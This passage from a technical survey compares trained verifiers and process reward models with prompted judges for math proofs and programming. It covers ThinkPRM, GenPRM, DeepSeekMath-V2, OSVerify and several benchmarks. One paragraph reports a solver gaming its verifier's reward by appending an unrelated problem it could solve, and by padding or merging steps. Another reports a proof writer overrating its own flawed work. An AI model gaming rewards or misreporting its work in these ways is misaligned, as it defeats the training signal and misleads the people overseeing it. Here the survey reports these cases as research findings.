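A rough calculation shows how much of the gain comes from having more usable outputs. If an unusable output counts as a miss, and the model would have judged those solutions as well as it judged the rest, the prompted 14-billion-parameter model would score 72.8 / 0.867 = 84.0 with no unusable outputs. It would score about 82 if 2.3% of its outputs were unusable, as with the trained model. So about 9 points of the 14.5-point gain come from more usable outputs, and about 5 from better judgement. On Omni-MATH, the same calculation gives usable outputs about three quarters of the gain. It may overstate their share on both, because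 a model probably loops most often on solutions it would have misjudged anyway.

The other models improved mainly in judgement. An increase in usable outputs accounts for about a third of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain and less than a tenth of the smallest model's. QwQ gained 22.5 points even though its share of unusable outputs nearly doubled.

A better prompt could also have closed much of the gap for the 14-billion-parameter model. When Khalifa and colleagues asked it to find the first wrong step before giving its yes or no, it scored 77.7 on OlympiadBench, with 17.0% of its outputs still unusable. By the same rough scaling, it would score about 94 if every output were usable, above the trained verifier's 87.3. This is only an extrapolation, but it is a reason to try simpler fixes before training a model of this size. A developer could compare a few prompts, ask again when the model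 gives no verdict, or cut the reasoning off and force a yes or no.

### Choosing solutions with ThinkPRM

Khalifa and colleagues next compared three checkers built from the same reasoning model: ThinkPRM, a prompted judge, and a discriminative process verifier trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training set. On 100 problems from MATH and the 2024 AIME competition, ThinkPRM was better than the judge at choosing among finished solutions, and at least as good as the discriminative verifier.

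The ThinkPRM paper also used the checkers during beam search, where a solver keeps several unfinished solutions, samples four possible next steps for each, and continues with those the checker scores highest. The smallest ThinkPRM beat the discriminative verifier by about 5 percentage points and also beat the judge.

These comparisons gave each checker the same number of solutions but not the same amount of compute. ThinkPRM writes a thousand tokens or more about each solution, while a discriminative verifier only reads it. A developer could use the extra compute to sample more solutions instead.

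The comparison with the prompted judge controlled for length. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions, Khalifa and colleagues made both ThinkPRM and the judge recheck their work up to three times, with phrases such as "Let me double check". At the same token budget, ThinkPRM scored 7.2 points higher than the judge, which got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM also scored 15 points higher than the discriminative verifier, which cannot use extra tokens.

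ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also did well in other subjects. With 32 solutions to choose from, it beat the discriminative verifier by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. These leads amount to about seven of the 86 physics questions and nine of the 200 programming problems. When Khalifa and colleagues trained on all 65,000 rationales, the verifier improved on MATH but got somewhat worse outside mathematics. A developer who needs a verifier for several subjects may therefore do better with the small training set.

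Most of ThinkPRM's scores are close to 0 or 1, which makes it harder to rank solutions that all look good. Once it has marked a step as wrong, it is also more likely to mark later steps as wrong, so its verdicts on those later steps are less trustworthy.

### Step labels without human annotators

ThinkPRM still depends on labels that people wrote. In the same month, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, showed how to make do with rollouts. The usual rule counts a step as correct if any completion after it reaches the right answer, so many wrong steps pass. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the rates before and after the step:

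*P* = share of completions that succeed after the step / share that succeed before it

A step is labeled correct if *P*, the success rate after the step divided by the rate before it, is at least 0.8. If 60% of completions succeed before a step and 30% after it, *P* is 0.5 and the step is labeled wrong, although the usual rule would accept it.

QwQ-32B, a later version of the model that wrote ThinkPRM's rationales, then checked each step in words and with a short program, which the software ran. Zhao and colleagues dropped a solution if any of QwQ's verdicts differed from the rollout labels. This left 23,000 examples, about half the data.

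GenPRM with 7 billion parameters scored 75.2 on ProcessBench's measure, and 80.5 when it averaged eight rationales. Training on the same data without rationales gave 60.0, so most of the improvement comes from the written reasoning. The new labelling rule added 2 points over the usual one, and running the programs also helped only a little.

GenPRM can also act as a critic. Two solvers used its comments to revise their answers, and their average score on four mathematics tests rose from 45.7% to 51.5% over three rounds. With comments from the reasoning model that GenPRM was built from, they reached 47.2%.

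*StepWiser* (2025) combines rollout labels with reinforcement learning. The solver first learns to divide its reasoning into coherent chunks, because line breaks often fall in the middle of an argument. Each chunk's label depends on how often completions that start before and after it succeed. The verifier then reasons about each chunk and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. This applies Heimdall's method to parts of a solution, and it doesn't require collecting or filtering rationales for the verifier to imitate.

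Rahman and colleagues used no answer key at all. In ScalePRM, Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict determined whether each step was labelled correct. The researchers then randomly picked one rationale from those whose verdicts matched the majority on every step. Eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems gave about 63,000 training examples for a 14-billion-parameter model.

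The resulting verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when Qwen3 checked each solution only once. Showing Qwen3 the right answer gave 66.4, slightly less than voting did. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that knows the final answer tends to accept flawed steps when the solution reaches that answer and to reject sound steps when it doesn't. GenRM's rationale writer benefited from a worked reference solution, but Qwen3 got only the final answer, so it had no reference steps to compare with.

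Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand. The majority verdict from Qwen3's checks matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The verifier still learns any mistake that Qwen3 makes in most of its checks.

The version that scored 67.5 marks the steps without explaining its verdicts. The version with rationales scored lower, at 65.7, whereas in GenPRM rationales raised the score. This may be because Rahman and colleagues started from a model that wasn't trained to reason at length, while GenPRM started from reasoning models. The prompted models in their comparison were all non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o. They did not include Qwen3-32B, which labeled the training data, so it is unclear whether the trained model judges better than Qwen3-32B.

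The rationales did help when the group used the verifiers' final yes or no as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter solver by reinforcement learning. The solver's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4% with rationales and to 44.1% without. Rewarding final answers that matched an answer key gave 43.9%. The verifier may have done better because matching against a key also rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

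That result required several precautions. Without restrictions on the format, the solver learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The verifier judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the tests fell to nearly zero. Developers who reward individual steps should also expect the solver to change how it divides its work into steps. When the share of correct steps counted towards the reward, the solver padded its work with trivial steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. When another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the solver put everything into a single step.

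### Trained and prompted models on ProcessBench

These are average F1 scores on the benchmark's own measure, as Zheng, Zhao and Rahman and their colleagues report them:

| Checker | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion parameters, eight rationales | Generative verifier | 82.6 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion, eight rationales | Generative verifier | 80.5 |
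| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | Discriminative verifier | 78.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | Prompted reasoning model | 71.5 |
| ScalePRM, 14 billion | Generative verifier without rationales | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 61.9 |

Within a few months, trained verifiers far smaller than GPT-4o closed most of the gap to o1-mini. But even when averaging eight rationales, the best of them scored 5 points below o1-mini's single-attempt result from 2024.

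In 2026, researchers still used ProcessBench, largely to compare ways of getting step labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports better error detection with its labels than with rollout labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a verifier trained without labels that beats its prompted judge by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), the strongest verifier overall was still Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a series from early 2025 trained with far more step supervision than its rivals.

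The benchmark therefore still separates trained verifiers from each other and from weaker prompted judges, but it is probably much less useful for comparing them with the best prompted models. o1-mini was already within 12 points of the maximum score, and reasoning models have improved greatly since then. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, particularly on the hardest problems, so a lead of two or three points near the top could be due to label errors.

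## Training a verifier for proofs without an answer key

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It writes both numbers as 2*k* + 1, adds them to get 4*k* + 2, and notes that this is even. The arithmetic is right, but the proof covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. An answer key wouldn't catch this error, because the problem already states the conclusion and a flawed proof can end with it too.

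Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but translating research mathematics into one takes a lot of work. A developer can instead pay experts to grade proofs written in ordinary language and train a verifier to predict the grades. However, a verifier can predict the right grade for a bad reason. If an expert gives the proof above a failing grade, a verifier that does the same because "4*k* + 2 is sometimes odd" earns full reward, even though it invented that fault. Code critics invent bugs too, but the contractors who trained CriticGPT could give lower ratings to critiques that did so, whereas a verifier rewarded only for its grade isn't penalized for a false explanation.

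### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with prompted judges. They collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the first wrong step, but in a long proof that step may be harmless while a later one invalidates the proof.

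Each judge gave a verdict and its reasons, and GPT-OSS-120B compared both with the expert's analysis. GPT-OSS-120B's grades agreed with those of human experts in 96.7% of cases. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs it accepts and the share of invalid proofs it rejects. In the stricter version, a verdict counts only if its reasons are also correct.

| Prompted judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for good reasons | Score on verdicts | Score with reasons |
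|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 65.1, the best result among the ten models tested. GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. It was also too strict, rejecting 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for things like conventional omissions or unusual notation. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient and accepted most of the invalid proofs.

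GPT-OSS-120B was one of the worst judges in the table, but it graded other judges' reasons almost as an expert would. This task was far easier because the model could compare those reasons with the expert's analysis. Even without that analysis, checking a specific criticism may be easier than finding the fault, and two of the recipes below depend on this.

### Expert grades and the faults behind them

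At DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for olympiad proofs and then used it to train a proof writer. They started with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the group had it revise them over several rounds. Experts then graded a random sample on a three-point scale:

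- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives a grade on the same scale. Unlike GenRM, it doesn't take its score from the probability of a "Yes". It trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward

*R* = *R*(format) × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)

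where *s* is the expert's grade and *s*′ the verifier's. *R*(format) is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave the odd-number proof a 0, the verifier earns 1 for a grade of 0, half as much for 0.5, and nothing for 1. What it writes about the proof makes no difference.

To change that, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses too. The experts asked whether the reported faults were real and whether they justified the grade. The group then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these quality grades. Checking reported faults in this way is called meta-verification. The verifier's reward became

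*R*(verifier) = *R*(format) × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*(meta)

where *R*(meta) is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct grade can't make up for an invented fault. If the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0, the whole reward is 0. The group then continued training on both kinds of expert grade, so that one model could check proofs and also check analyses of proofs.

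On proofs held out from training, meta-verification raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. The real improvement in the analyses may be smaller, because the meta-verifier produced both scores and the verifier had just been trained to score well with it. Shao and colleagues don't report how experts would have graded the new analyses.

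### A proof writer rewarded for admitting faults

The verifier's grades can serve directly as rewards for a model that writes proofs. But Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the proof writer to assess its own work in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. The writer adds an analysis and a grade in the verifier's format, and its reward is

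*R* = *R*(format) × [0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*(meta)]

Here *s* is the verifier's grade for the proof, *s*′ is the writer's own grade, and *R*(meta) is the quality of the self-assessment. These are the highest rewards the formula allows in six cases:

| Verifier's grade | Writer's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
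| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer receives 0.24 for a failed proof if it admits the failure, and nothing if it claims success. A correct proof is still worth much more, so the best strategy is to look for faults and fix them before submitting. The prompt explains how the proof will be graded, so the writer doesn't have to learn this by trial and error.

When a single response is too short to fix everything, the writer can try again, starting from its last proof and self-assessment. On problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), average proof quality rose substantially as the number of allowed attempts increased to eight. The writer's own grades were also good at identifying its better proofs, although the verifier scored proof quality in both cases.

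### Labels from repeated checking

As the writer improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and experts need longer to grade each proof. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labels:

1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes *m* meta-verification checks. The analysis stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest grade stand, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the group drops the proof or sends it to an expert.

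Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2, which are invented values. Six analyses of the odd-number proof find no errors, and two give it a 0 because it covers only equal numbers. If most checks confirm both complaints, the label is 0. A majority vote like ScalePRM's would have passed the proof by six to two. Here two analyses are enough to fail it, because one confirmed fatal error makes a proof invalid however many analyses missed it.

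In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. The main risk is an error that the verifier misses in all *n* analyses. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs with that kind of error.

### Competition results

For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses checking each proof. It then rewrote the highest-scoring proofs, using analyses that mostly reported faults, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

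| Competition | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 118 of 120 points |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. Mathematical experts, not named in the paper, graded the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's result at the same IMO was officially certified, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

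The scores are good evidence for the whole system, since the experts graded proofs that the system had selected using its own checks. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work. However, Shao and colleagues don't compare their verifier with a prompted judge on expert-graded proofs. They report that their writer beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own, but the verifier graded those proofs, and only DeepSeek's writer had been trained to score well with it.

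### Learning mathematics or learning to be strict

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after training it as a verifier, a comparison missing from DeepSeek's results. They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on about 3,000 human-graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. They tested both versions of the model with two prompts. The plain prompt came from the same corpus and is lenient about small mistakes. The strict prompt instructs the model to act as an olympiad grader and pass a proof only if it rigorously justifies every step.

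The table gives results on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, with each proof judged by the majority of five verdicts. Precision and recall are for accepting valid proofs, not for finding errors. The last two columns cover a separate set of solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers, where "correct" means only that the final answer is right.

| Checker | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs | F1 on proofs | Precision on final answers | Recall on final answers |
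|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 37.2 | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Strict prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3 | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained, plain prompt | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8 | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Trained, strict prompt | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4 | 66.3% | 22.7% |

With the plain prompt, training appears to nearly double F1, and switching to the strict prompt without training does just as well. On a second set of 429 proofs, the trained model had an F1 of 69.7, against 64.3 for the strict prompt without training. Training also made the choice of prompt matter much less, which helps a developer who doesn't know which prompt is best.

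Half of the solutions had the correct final answer, so a judge that accepted solutions at random would have a precision of 50%. Training raised the model's precision by about two points, which is within the noise, while the share of correct-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. Some of these rejections may be fair, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Still, if the model had become better at following the mathematics, the solutions it accepted should have been right more often. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it mainly learned to notice missing justifications and to apply a stricter standard. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training, reached a precision of 86.2% on the same solutions with the plain prompt.

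The training data may have contributed to this. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs, and it judged 75.3% of the corpus's test proofs correctly, more than Claude Sonnet 4. They also tried a rule that rejects a proof if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise accepts it only if the proof contains a row of three hyphens. This rule was right 65.1% of the time, beating GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separated sections with hyphens. As with Heimdall, the remedy is to include both valid and invalid proofs of each problem, but here the data also needs both kinds from each model.

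Noisy labels were another obstacle. The corpus's creators estimate that its human graders were right about 90.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B already agreed with the labels on 87.7% of the test proofs. A model that strong had too little room to improve, so the group trained a weaker one.

Strong prompted judges also accept flawed proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues gave GPT-5 48 proofs that GPT-OSS models had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither showing it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this. Every proof it accepted was wrong, though a false acceptance rate of 15% might be tolerable in a set where most proofs were valid.

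In another test, GPT-OSS-120B divided each proof into steps, judged the steps separately, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. Precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 78.5% to 36.4%. Judging more steps gave the model more chances to object to something harmless.

### Finding a fault and confirming it

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, break up the proof as well, but check every objection before rejecting anything. Their system, OSVerify, is meant for research problems, where valid proofs are rare and an expert reads everything the checker accepts. Rejecting a valid proof could lose a discovery, so they set a limit on false rejection and try to catch as many invalid proofs as possible within it. The average number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one kept is

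1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the share of proofs that are valid, *c* the share of invalid proofs caught, and *f* the false rejection rate. If 5% of proofs are valid and the checker rejects 5% of those, catching 36% of the invalid proofs leaves the expert about 14 to read for each valid one. Catching 58% reduces that to about nine.

OSVerify first uses a proposer to look for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in smaller parts, always with the full proof in view. A validator then considers each reported error separately and judges it 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any error received, and the system rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold. The validator does much the same job as DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but it runs while the checker is in use and not only during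 training.

The table gives the share of invalid proofs caught with GPT-OSS-120B as the model and the false rejection rate held to 5%. Putnam100 has undergraduate competition problems, Hard2Verify has hard competition problems with AI-written solutions, and FirstProof-Eval has research problems.

| Checker | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompted judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
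| Prompted judge, 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, untrained | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The judge can find errors and still score 0, because a single yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust. If the judge rejects more than 5% of the valid proofs, it can stay within the limit only by accepting every proof. When Nie and colleagues raised the limit to 10%, the same judge's score on FirstProof-Eval rose from 0 to 43.3%. Sixteen votes do better largely because the developer can then choose how many votes against a proof are needed to reject it.

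Untrained OSVerify outscored a 16-vote baseline by 32.0 points on Putnam100, 15.5 on Hard2Verify and 22.1 on FirstProof-Eval. The gain comes from looking for errors in parts of the proof and checking each one separately, not from extra computing. On Putnam100, with about 128,000 tokens per proof, voting caught 41.4% of the invalid proofs and untrained OSVerify caught 86.2%. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 made almost no difference.

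Training the validator added another 19.2 points on Putnam100 and 4.3 on FirstProof-Eval but lowered the result on Hard2Verify by 1.5 points. The training set had 1,687 reported errors. Every error reported in a valid proof counted as not substantial. For invalid proofs, the untrained validator judged each reported error five times with access to a reference solution, and the group kept the error as substantial if at least three verdicts agreed that it was. During training, the validator received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

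The large gain on Putnam100 calls for caution, partly because more than 60% of the training examples came from other Putnam problems. The valid proofs in Putnam100 are official solutions and the invalid ones are by AI models, so a validator could do well by learning to trust the official style. It might also have learned something more useful, such as not objecting to routine steps that short official solutions omit. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and the invalid solutions, style is less of a clue, and training didn't help. Nie and colleagues give another reason for that result: the untrained validator was already confirming nearly all the real errors the proposer found. In that case, a better search for errors would help more than a better validator. When they used a different method to find errors, the share caught on Hard2Verify rose to 94.4% with no training.

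A better model can also take the place of training. Untrained OSVerify with GPT-5-mini caught 60.0% of the invalid proofs on FirstProof-Eval, close to the 62.3% that GPT-OSS-120B caught with a trained validator. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini caught 82.9% with voting alone, and OSVerify raised that by only 2.8 points.

These test sets have only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows two false rejections on Putnam100 and one on each of the others. Nie and colleagues also used the test proofs to choose the table's thresholds. When they used 100 other valid Putnam solutions instead, untrained OSVerify wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid proofs and still caught 77.6% of the invalid ones. The sixteen-vote method caught no invalid proofs, because the procedure found no threshold safe enough to use.

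With frontier models in place of GPT-OSS-120B, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after corrections. The result is promising for research use, but it doesn't show how many false reports an expert would have to read.

### A trained verifier against frontier judges

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier and compared it with the strongest prompted judges from their benchmark. They started with Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and about 2,000 expert analyses of proofs. GPT-OSS-120B compared the verifier's analysis of each proof with the expert's, and the reward depended on how well they matched. The model doing this meta-verification needs no special training because it is given the expert's analysis.

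They added the recipe's parts one at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs held out of training. The score again combines valid proofs accepted with invalid proofs rejected, and it does not account for the verifier's reasons for its verdicts.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-5.5, highest effort | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| Prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |
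| Prompted Intern-S2-Preview | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained, reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained, reward for reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-graded proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the verifier for its reasons improved the score by 2.6 points, which could be chance with so few proofs. The extra expert-graded proofs were mostly invalid, and they made the verifier reject too many proofs. The largest gain, 12.7 points, came from adding about 1,200 valid proofs. The group had models repair their own flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then kept the repaired proofs that strong models approved. A developer with a similar collection of graded proofs may well gain more from adding valid examples than from designing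 a better reward.

The fairest comparison is 79.1 for the verifier against 70.6 for GPT-5.5, because the prompted judges didn't get eight passes. The verifier has a clear lead despite being a much smaller model. However, the extra training proofs were for problems in the group's own benchmark, so the verifier had probably seen other proofs of many test problems. Its lead may be smaller on new problems.

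Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof is also risky when valid proofs are rare. Nie and colleagues tried a similar rule with untrained judges, rejecting a proof if any of 16 verdicts was negative. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, both of their models exceeded even the 10% limit on false rejection under this rule. Kong and colleagues' verifier does much better under their rule, but it still rejects about a fifth of the valid proofs, roughly four times a 5% limit.

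## Comparing trained checkers with prompted judges on equal terms

Kong and colleagues' small trained verifier beat GPT-5.5 at judging proofs, while Mahdavi and colleagues gained about as much from a stricter prompt as from training. Both results can be right, because studies differ in what else they change along with training. Crediting a gain to training requires ruling out the trained checker's other advantages over the prompted judge as the cause.

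### What has to be equal

Measuring what training adds to a checker requires comparing it with the same model before training. If a trained Qwen model beats a prompted GPT-4o, the Qwen model may already have been the better judge before it was trained. A developer choosing between two checkers, however, can reasonably compare any models and will also care about their prices.

Each side should also get the same number of checks. Running Kong and colleagues' verifier eight times instead of once added three points with no further training.

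Access to a reference solution can matter more than whether a checker is trained or prompted. A judge given the correct answer to a math problem, say $34, only has to recognize that a response of $42 doesn't match. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for checkers that are given a reference answer, reports that the reference is important for checking.

How a study reads the scores can also decide the result. In GenRM, a majority vote discarded the prompted judge's finer distinctions, while the trained verifiers kept theirs. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how coarse scores affect a prompted judge. It had reasoning models rate programs one at a time from 1 to 5, then checked whether the correct program in each pair got the higher rating. Between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B ranked 46% of the pairs correctly and 7% wrongly, and tied on the other 47%. When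 it saw both programs together and had to choose one, it was right 77% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the accuracy of its ratings to about 69%, so ties account for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two methods.

The last condition is how closely the test resembles the training data. For Mahan and colleagues' model, the gain from training halved on unfamiliar reasoning problems and disappeared outside reasoning, so reporting only one of these results would give a very incomplete account of the gain.

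The table below applies the five conditions to the main comparisons. It includes studies of particular recipes and two studies that tested other people's trained judges, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) and the later study by Jiang and colleagues. For the first four conditions, "Yes" means that the trained checker and the prompted judge were equal in that respect. For the fifth, it means that the test was clearly different from the training data. The last column gives the change in points on each study's own measure, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

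| Comparison | Same base model | Same number of checks | Same access to a reference | Scores read the same way | Test unlike training data | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRM, grade-school problems | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Better at all sizes |
| Heimdall, 2025 competition | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | About +21 |
| CTRL, CodeContests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | No | +3.4 |
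| Mahan and colleagues, RewardBench reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | +10.6 |
| ThinkPRM, Omni-MATH at equal length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | +7.2 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025 proofs, best prompt for each | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| Nie and colleagues, Putnam100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | +19.2 |
| Nie and colleagues, Hard2Verify and FirstProof-Eval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | −1.5 and +4.3 |
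| Kong and colleagues, before and after training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | +17.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, Skywork judges, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | +12.6 and +5.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, RM-R1 judges, 14 and 32 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | −1.6 and −5.1 |

Among the comparisons with a shared base model, the two largest gains came on tests close to the training data. On less familiar tests, the effect of training seems to depend on the starting model. The Llama models in Mahan and colleagues' study and in JudgeBench were not reasoning models, and training raised their scores by 5 to 13 points. When training started from a reasoning model, the change ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.2. This would make sense if much of what the Llama models learned was to work through an answer before judging it, which a reasoning model already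 does. However, there are only a few comparisons of each kind, and the training recipes also differed.

### Tests by outside groups

People who build a trained judge usually also choose the benchmark and the judges to compare it with, so tests by others are a useful check. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues collected 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and scored nothing for a pair if its two verdicts disagreed. A judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, so the many trained judges that scored between 25% and 50% were not necessarily worse than guessing, although Tan and colleagues take 50% as the guessing rate.

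Skywork, a developer of open models, trained two judges from Llama 3.1. The smaller scored 53.4%, while the same Llama model scored 40.9% when prompted. The larger scored 57.4%, against 52.3% for its prompted counterpart. But the prompted models could declare a tie and Skywork's judges could not. A tie counted as a failure if the model declared it both times, so some of the trained judges' gain may come from having to choose. In a more extreme case, a prompted Mistral model declared a tie in 618 of 700 comparisons and scored 6.6%, while Prometheus 2, trained from a Mistral model, scored 34.9%. (Tan and colleagues' direct comparison lists 38.3% for Prometheus 2, but elsewhere that is its score on the knowledge questions alone.) As with ThinkPRM's base models, which often gave no usable verdict, much of the apparent gain comes from the baseline's failure to answer in the required form.

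Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o about as much as training helped the larger Llama. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when prompted only to give its preferred answer, and 56.6% when prompted to solve the question first. With the second prompt, reasoning models did far better than any trained judge in the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning effort. o3-mini was right on all 42 coding pairs, while Skywork's larger judge was right on 48% of them.

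Discriminative models also did well. A reward model that Skywork trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.3%, nine points higher than the judge Skywork trained from the same model. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order of the answers cannot change the result. This is a considerable advantage on JudgeBench and may explain part of the lead.

CodeJudgeBench repeated this kind of test in 2025 with harder material and more reasoning models. For each of 5,352 pairs made from competition programming problems, the judge has to pick the correct program, the correct repair of a faulty program, or the correct test case. Jiang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing scores 50%. Earlier judges trained from models without long reasoning scored between 53% and 57%, even at 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning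 model given only a prompt, scored 65.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.1%.

The most informative comparison in CodeJudgeBench involves four related models. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is an open reasoning model, and three groups had trained it further for different purposes.

| Further training | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| To judge answers (RM-R1) | 65.5% | 67.8% | 56.0% | 63.1% |
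| To write code (DeepCoder) | 65.9% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
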